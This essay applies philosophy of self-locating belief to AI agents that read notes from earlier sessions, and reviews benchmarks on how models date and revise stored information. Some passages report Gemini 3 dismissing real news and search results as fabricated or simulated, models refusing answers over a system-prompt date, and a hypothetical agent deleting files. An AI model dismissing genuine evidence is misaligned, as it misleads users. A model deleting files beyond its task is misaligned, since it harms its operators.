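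A shared note can also put an agent in a situation close to Sleeping Beauty's. Suppose an agent writes a note on Monday, and separate sessions read it on Tuesday and Wednesday. If Tuesday's session changes nothing and neither session is told the date, both start from the same weights and the same text. Monday's session then has two successors, and neither can tell which one it is. A line in the note such as "you will read this on Tuesday" would mislead Wednesday's session.

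Elga would say that each session should give the two days equal credence. *Against Self-Location* (2024) denies that reason requires this. It holds that there may be a compelling way to distribute credence over whole possible worlds, but that a believer can then divide each world's share among its centres in any consistent way. In Moss's formula, this would leave P_now open, so two sessions could reasonably disagree about whether it is Tuesday or Wednesday.

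But the paper is about pure self-locating uncertainty, in which a believer already has a full outside description of everyone she might be. Agents will seldom be in that position for long, because they can usually check a clock, a session number, or which files they have open. It would also be enough for each session that reads the note to add a line saying so.

### Records that someone else has changed

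People sometimes write or edit an agent's records. The notes in Claude Code are plain text files that users can change or delete at any time, and users also write separate instruction files that Claude reads at the start of each session. Developers can also supply a summary instead of having the model write one. Earlier replies in a conversation may also come from another model. Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, a comparison that a user posted online, includes a warning to Claude that people can switch models during a conversation and that the earlier model may have a different cutoff.

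As with the traveller's memory in Shangri La, the agent should ask how likely it would be to find such a record if its content were false. Suppose it finds a note saying that some tests passed. If it ignored the note, its credence that they passed would be 0.6, and it is certain that the note would be there if they had. If there is a 0.1 chance that the note would be there even if they had failed, because of a mistake or an edit, the agent's credence should rise to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1), or about 0.94. If that chance is 0.5, it should rise only to 0.75.

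An agent needs an independent way to judge that chance, just as a person who suspects that someone is a spy does. A record of changes to the file might help if whoever edited the note couldn't also edit the record. The trained weights are also fairly independent, because changing a note doesn't change them, but they may be out of date, as they were about the president. Whether an agent should trust its weights or its notes therefore depends on whether the matter could have changed since the cutoff and on who could have edited the notes.

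A developer's settings can remove part of the record without making anything false. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that clears the results of earlier tool use, such as the contents of files, before the conversation reaches Claude. Claude may then have a conclusion without the evidence for it. Suppose it concluded from a customer's email that she probably wanted the blue design. If Claude finds the email again after the text has been cleared, it may count the email as a second piece of evidence and become too confident, as you did when you met the biologist again.

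### Whether agents have self-locating beliefs

*Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that many models can correctly name the capital of France, so it is natural to say that they know it, and knowledge is a kind of belief. If this is right, an agent that can correctly tell you what day it is seems to have at least one self-locating belief.

However, the paper adds that a system can carry information without believing it, and that even a state that represents the world may not be a belief unless it is subject to the standards of correctness that apply to beliefs. A sceptic can therefore say that the agent is only copying the date from its system prompt. *Un-considering Contextual Information* (Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz, 2025) used 1,600 multiple-choice questions to test the correct use of words such as "I" and "tomorrow", but correct use is not enough for belief either. Someone can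 understand what "tomorrow" means in a sentence without having any view about what day it is.

anotherpanacea argues that when a chatbot says "I can help you", the word "I" only marks its role in the conversation. An actor who says "I will avenge my father" is referring to Hamlet, within the play, and similarly the chatbot's "I" refers to the assistant in the conversation. On this view, most language models have nothing inside them that stands for this particular instance of the model at this particular moment. They can describe a system like themselves, but they can't realise that they are that system, as Perry realised that he was the messy shopper.

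But anotherpanacea also allows that a chat session has something like a world, a centre and a time. A system could reason about itself in the full sense if it had a lasting identifier, a record of the time, a memory of its own actions and a model of how its outputs affect what happens later. An agent with a session number, dated notes and a log of its actions already has the first three in text. Anotherpanacea could reply that this only gives the actor a longer script. But Ana also gets the date from a calendar, and nobody concludes that she doesn't really believe it.

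Perry's test was whether a belief explains a change in behaviour. Suppose an agent finds from a log that session 14 deleted an important file, and starts looking for session 14 to stop it deleting more. It then checks its own number, finds that it is session 14, and stops. The natural explanation is that the agent came to believe it was the one deleting files. A sceptic can reply that a simple program could also compare two numbers and stop, and we wouldn't say it had discovered anything about itself.

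Schwarz's point that sensory information is always centred suggests a position in between. If an agent runs a command that lists the files on a computer, the result is about that computer at that moment, even if it includes no name or date. The agent has to treat the result as being about its own situation to act on it sensibly. It could do so without any general idea of itself, so it may have self-locating information in this limited sense even if anotherpanacea is right about the word "I".

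Without settling the dispute, a developer can treat Moss's procedure as a design for what the agent should do with its notes, much as Schwarz treats updating rules as design instructions. Some of the work doesn't need a language model. Siavoshian and colleagues say that ordinary code is clearer and more reliable for simple checks, such as whether stored data has expired. Code could also replace "tomorrow" with a calendar date when the agent saves a note, and work out how many days have passed when a later session opens it.

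## What tests show about how AI systems date and revise stored information

Code can work out that a note is two days old, but the language model reading it still has to use that information. Researchers have tested whether models can tell the present date, whether they allow for time that passes between messages, and whether they replace stored facts that are no longer true. Nobody seems to have tested Moss's procedure, but each experiment bears on at least one of its inputs: what the agent recalls, how much time has passed, or what it has newly learned.

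### The present date

In 2024, Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), it has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories, so an overall score is a poor measure of how well a model handles dates. Some later experiments test only dates.

The obvious way to find out which year a model treats as the present is to ask it. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues also infer the year from the model's verb tenses. They give the model the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and measure the probability of each possible next word. If "was" and "were" are together more probable than "is", "are" and "will", the model is treating 1960 as past. By this measure, the model's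 present year is the first one for which "was" and "were" are less probable.

For 13 base models, which have learned only to continue text, the year they treated as the present differed from the end of their training data by 0.85 years on average. So a model that has no other information writes roughly as if its training period had just ended. "Dated Data", a 2024 paper, estimates the cutoff from how well a model predicts text of different dates, and its method was off by 2.71 years for the same models.

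The researchers then put a current year in the system prompt, trying every year from 1900 to 2250:

| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Verb tenses match the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo2-1B, with training on such prompts | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| OLMo2-1B, without it | 50.7% | 1.4% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The right-hand column may make the models look worse than they are, since there is good reason to doubt a prompt that says it is 1900 or 2250. OLMo2-1B's tenses did match when the prompt gave 2029, only a few years after its training data ends. Models may therefore handle an ordinary gap of a year or two better.

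Still, the two methods often give different years for the same model. When van Adrichem and colleagues edited a model's weights to shift one of these years, the other hardly changed. This supports the argument in *Semantic Bayesian World Models* that a language model's credences attach to wordings rather than propositions. There seems to be no single stored belief about the year for a date in the prompt to replace.

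The date in the prompt is new evidence, so this experiment tests the third input. It comes closer than most to measuring credences because it uses probabilities, but they are probabilities of words. A high probability for "was" after "In 2024 there" is not the same as a high credence that 2024 is over.

Some models openly reject the date in their prompt. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) changed the date in the system prompt and measured models' scores on ordinary benchmarks. For two Llama models, scores fell by at least 10 percentage points in 18 combinations of date and benchmark. In those combinations, the models refused to answer or questioned the date in 11% to 52% of their outputs. The Llama prompt format prints a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 directly above the date, so any earlier date contradicts it. But four other model families also print a cutoff next to the date and showed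 no significant loss of this kind.

Users have reported a similar problem with Google's Gemini 3. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer describes asking it to edit an article about recent events. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, but the model reasoned that this date was in the future and treated the article as fiction. The news site Storyboard18 reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed the model news articles and screenshots from 2025, and it called them fabricated. It accepted the date only after he turned on its search tool. Search results didn't always help, though. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* quotes reasoning from February 2026 in which the model called its own search results "almost certainly simulated", although its final answers were nearly always reasonable.

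These anecdotes don't show how often this happens, but they suggest that the mistake lies in the model's credence about the date before it sees new evidence. Suppose a model gives credence 0.01 to its being late 2025, and thinks a convincing article from late 2025 is ten times as likely to turn up if it really is late 2025 as if it isn't. After reading the article, its credence should be 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 0.09. The model has updated correctly and still concludes that the article is probably fake. Its initial credence was too low, because people nearly always use a model well after its training data ends.

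People rarely ask models how confident they are of the date. In *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*, the blogger sphelps asked several models what they could infer from a single conversation, and how confidently. GPT-5.5 had "very high" confidence, which it defined as about 99% or more, but only that the prompt gave the date as 9 May 2026. In Anthropic's web app, Claude Opus 4.7 had high confidence that the prompt gave this date and "medium-high" confidence that the date was real, because a test might use a made-up one. Claude treated the date as evidence that could be misleading, as an agent should if it might be in a test. But sphelps asked each model only once in each application, and "medium-high" is too vague to use in a calculation.

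A model may also be wrong about how old its training data is. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates cutoffs by testing what models know about events from different dates. Grok-4's stated cutoff was November 2023, but its knowledge ran to late 2024, matching the date announced by its developer, xAI. If Grok-4 used its stated cutoff to estimate how out of date it was, it would be off by about a year.

### Time between messages

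Besides knowing the date, an agent needs to notice how long ago it learned other things. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* tests this with 1,864 short conversations in which a model has already used a tool, for instance to look up a share price. The user then asks a question that the earlier result would answer if it were still accurate. The model can rely on that result or use the tool again. Each conversation has three versions that differ only in how much time passes before the last question.

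At least five people judged each version. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions where the judges clearly agreed on whether to use the tool, and compared 18 models' choices with the judges' choices. The score gives equal weight to cases that call for the tool and cases that don't, so random guessing gets 50%. The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message.

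The timestamps made most models use the tool more often, including when the judges thought it unnecessary. Models also used it more in longer conversations, so they may have been using the number of messages to judge how old the information was. Telling the models how much time had passed hardly helped, so the difficulty doesn't seem to be subtraction. Six Qwen3 models mentioned timestamps in their written reasoning in less than 4% of cases.

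Reminding models to consider elapsed time made little difference. Detailed examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but few other models, and additional training on part of the data greatly improved small models. The models tested are now old, so newer ones may do better.

This test isolates the effect of elapsed time, because the recalled information and the question stay the same. But it measures only choices, and two models with credences of 0.6 and 0.95 that the share price has changed might both look it up again. The choice also depends on how much effort the tool takes to use, and it is scored against what the judges preferred.

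*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tests a situation closer to that of an agent reading its own notes. A user returns to a saved conversation and makes the same request after gaps of different lengths, so only the elapsed time can change the correct advice. Across five model set-ups, the paper finds a sharp difference between obtaining the current time and using it in the final advice.

The paper also separates the passage of time from evidence about how events turned out, much as Moss separates her two steps. Suppose Ana tells an agent on Wednesday that she has an exam on Friday, and returns the following Monday. The agent can infer that Friday has passed, but it would have to learn from Ana whether she took the exam. The experiment tests the agent's advice, so it doesn't show what credence the agent gives to her having taken it.

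Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, applied the same idea to documents. They took 50 recommendations that official sources had later reversed. They gave each model the old recommendation twice, once with a date on which it was still valid and once with a later date. Changing the date alone had only a small effect on the answers. When the text also included the date the recommendation stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 cases when that date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table.

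These results show that large models can compare two dates when told which ones to compare. They are weaker evidence that models ignore elapsed time. A reader who knows only that a medical guideline is six years old can't tell whether it has changed. A careful reader would become less confident in it, but might still choose it over the alternative. A test that asked for probabilities could detect this loss of confidence, which a choice between two answers can't reveal.

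Models also have trouble timing their own work, because they usually don't know how many tokens they produce per second. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), which tests models' estimates on 68 tasks, notes that 200 tokens might take 4 seconds on a fast chip and 20 seconds on a home computer. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of how well agents estimate and control their running time, reports that agents keep failing even when they have timestamps.

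### Outdated memories and good ones

Early tests of long-term memory, such as LongMemEval from 2024, mostly measured whether a system could find what a user had told it. In *STALE* (2026), Chao, Bai and colleagues test whether it notices that the information no longer holds, even if nobody says so. For example, a user mentions cycling to work every day, and months later mentions having broken a leg. The benchmark has 400 such cases, hidden among up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation, with three questions about each:

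- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work
- a question that takes the old fact for granted, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day"
- an ordinary request that depends on the new fact, such as a request for a commuting plan

| System | Direct question | Old fact taken for granted | Ordinary request | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
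| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the models without a separate memory system. It often recognised that a fact was out of date when asked directly, but accepted the fact when a question assumed it was still true. Systems can also fail after finding the new information. LightMem, a memory system that works with GPT-4o-mini, retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact was still true, but still got 99% of those wrong.

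CUPMem, the researchers' prototype, makes the decision earlier. When new information arrives, it looks for stored facts that the information might affect and marks each one as still valid, outdated, replaced or uncertain. It keeps outdated facts as history. Ana does much the same when she stops believing that it is 3:00 but still believes that it was 3:00 when she looked at her watch.

*STALE* tests how new evidence affects recalled information. It scores only answers, though some of its cases seem to need degrees of confidence. In one, a user who has said they live in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in their boot, where it had gone to escape the dry heat. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland. But they might be on holiday, and an agent that was 70% confident they had moved would arguably be more reasonable than one that was certain.

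The middle column of scores is also hard to interpret. If a user with a broken leg later says they ride every day, that is evidence the leg has healed, so an agent that believes them may be reasoning well. But it could still ask about the leg, and the very low scores suggest that most systems didn't notice any conflict.

Another limitation of *STALE* is that the old fact has changed in every case, so a system could do well by discarding each old memory as soon as anything related came up. *PACMI* (2026) includes cases that would catch this. Each of its 100 cases has six memories. The first supports the second, a third depends on the second, and new evidence undermines this chain. The other three are a related memory that is still valid, one that only sounds similar, and one about something else. The questions ask about both the present and past states, and one assumes the outdated state is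 still current. To do well, an agent has to stop treating outdated memories as current, keep relying on the valid ones, and remember the past state.

The evidence that models give up correct beliefs is clearer when those beliefs come from their training. Ahmed and colleagues first asked questions without any document and kept those that a model answered correctly. They then added a document with advice that had since been withdrawn. GPT-5.5 changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers to wrong ones. Instructions to follow the document raised the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned from 30% to 66% for Llama and from 37% to 75% for Qwen. Four open models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they were good at using documents but bad at judging which ones still applied.

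MemoryAgentBench's test of selective forgetting rewards the habit that causes these mistakes. A conversation gives a fact and later corrects it, and the right answer is always the correction. *CMI-Mem* (2026) explains that these facts are deliberately fictional, so an agent must ignore what it knows about the real world. With the same prompt and memory system, the small model Qwen3-4B and the much more capable Qwen3.7-Max both scored 44.2. *CMI-Mem* warns that such scores partly reflect the benchmark's unusual design.

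Sometimes an agent fails before it can reason about its memories. Many memory systems retrieve the entries whose wording is most similar to the question. *StaleBench* (2026) gives the example of a memory with two entries, one of them outdated, about which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for. Both match the question about equally well, and for real facts like this one, the search returned the outdated entry 53% of the time, slightly worse than chance. If the agent then gives the wrong team, the error is in recall and isn't evidence about how the agent updates.

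There may also be no way to tell which of two memories is right. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tests how agents handle such conflicts. It rewards an agent for noticing the conflict, comparing explanations and asking for the missing information. These are sensible responses to uncertainty, but an agent could do all of them without having any particular credence in either memory.

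### Telling the two steps from plain conditionalization

An agent could do well on most of these tests without following Moss's procedure. If it always trusted the newest entry in its memory, it would pass the selective forgetting test without estimating how much time had passed or having any credences. To find out whether an agent uses the two steps, a researcher needs a problem where those steps give different probabilities from other methods.

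Several experiments measure the probabilities models assign. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) finds that larger and more capable base models assign probabilities that fit Bayes' theorem better. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models' tendency to agree with users, compares the probabilities models state before and after new evidence with those Bayes' theorem requires. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) examines whether a model's present prediction equals the average of the predictions it might make next, and reports that in earlier experiments with artificial data, modern models' predictions did not have this property. Schwarz's argument against the pulling rule relied on a similar property.

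But no time passes in these experiments when evidence is added, so the earlier credences never go out of date. A model could succeed at all of them and still be as confident today that "it is Monday" as it was yesterday.

Moss's mermaid case fills this gap, because the two steps and plain conditionalization give different answers to it. But the correct answer is an even split between two days, which a model might also give if it ignored the earlier credences. A version of the case with uneven numbers avoids this problem.

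Suppose an agent reads a note from an earlier session. The note gives a probability of 0.4 that it was written on Monday, 0.1 on Tuesday and 0.5 on Wednesday. A reliable log shows that exactly one day has passed since then. A user the agent trusts then mentions that today isn't Thursday. The researcher asks the agent for the probability of each day it might now be.

| Method | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
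| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both steps | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Plain conditionalization, with Monday ruled out | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Copying the note | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Using the evidence first, then moving forward a day | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Ignoring the note's probabilities | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The first step moves the note's credences to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. The second removes the 0.5 for Thursday and doubles the other two credences. Plain conditionalization makes Wednesday much more likely than Tuesday, while the two steps make Tuesday much more likely than Wednesday, so even rough answers would distinguish the two methods.

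The researcher should also change one input at a time. If the user says nothing about the day, the right answer is 0.4 for Tuesday, 0.1 for Wednesday and 0.5 for Thursday. If two days have passed and it isn't Thursday, the two steps give about 0.44 for Wednesday and 0.56 for Friday, whereas plain conditionalization makes Wednesday certain. If no time has passed, the agent should keep the note's probabilities. This last version would detect an agent that moves dates forward even when no time has passed.

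The researcher can also ask how likely it is that someone wrote the note on a Monday. This is a de dicto proposition about the note, so its probability should stay at 0.4 through the first step and rise to 0.8 after the user's remark. If an agent gives 0.8 to "today is Tuesday" but 0.4 to "the note is from a Monday", it hasn't connected its belief about the present with its belief about the past. The researcher should ask the two questions in separate copies of the conversation, so that the first answer can't influence the second.

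Models may have read about the mermaid case during training, so the test needs many versions with different numbers, days and wordings. The researcher also has to check that the answers make sense as probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) does this for forecasts of real events by testing whether a model's probabilities for related events are consistent, both in separate chats and within a single chat.

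Even consistently correct probabilities wouldn't show how the agent reached them. It might write down the credences from the first step while reasoning, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always determine what it does. In the experiment on repeated tool use, Qwen3-1.7B concluded in its reasoning that no tool was necessary but used one anyway in about a quarter of cases. The three largest Qwen3 models did this in about 2% of cases.

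Examining a model's internal states might help. Ahmed and colleagues took a model's internal state from processing one date and inserted it where the model was processing another. In two large models, this strongly changed which answer the model preferred, while doing the same with the document's own date had almost no effect. A researcher could try this with "one day has passed" and "two days have passed" and check whether the final probabilities change as the first step requires. If they do, that would show that the agent uses the elapsed time, but not that it forms a provisional credence.

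The test also can't distinguish Moss's procedure from a rival, the successor rule, which gives the same probabilities if the earlier session expected the next one to begin a day later. To separate the two, the researcher could add the earlier session's forecast of the gap to the note, remove the log, and give the later session a misleading clue about how much time has passed. That would recreate the coma case, where Moss's procedure gives 0.9 or 0.09 depending on which information goes into the first step. An agent's answer could then be evidence against one way of applying her procedure but not the other.
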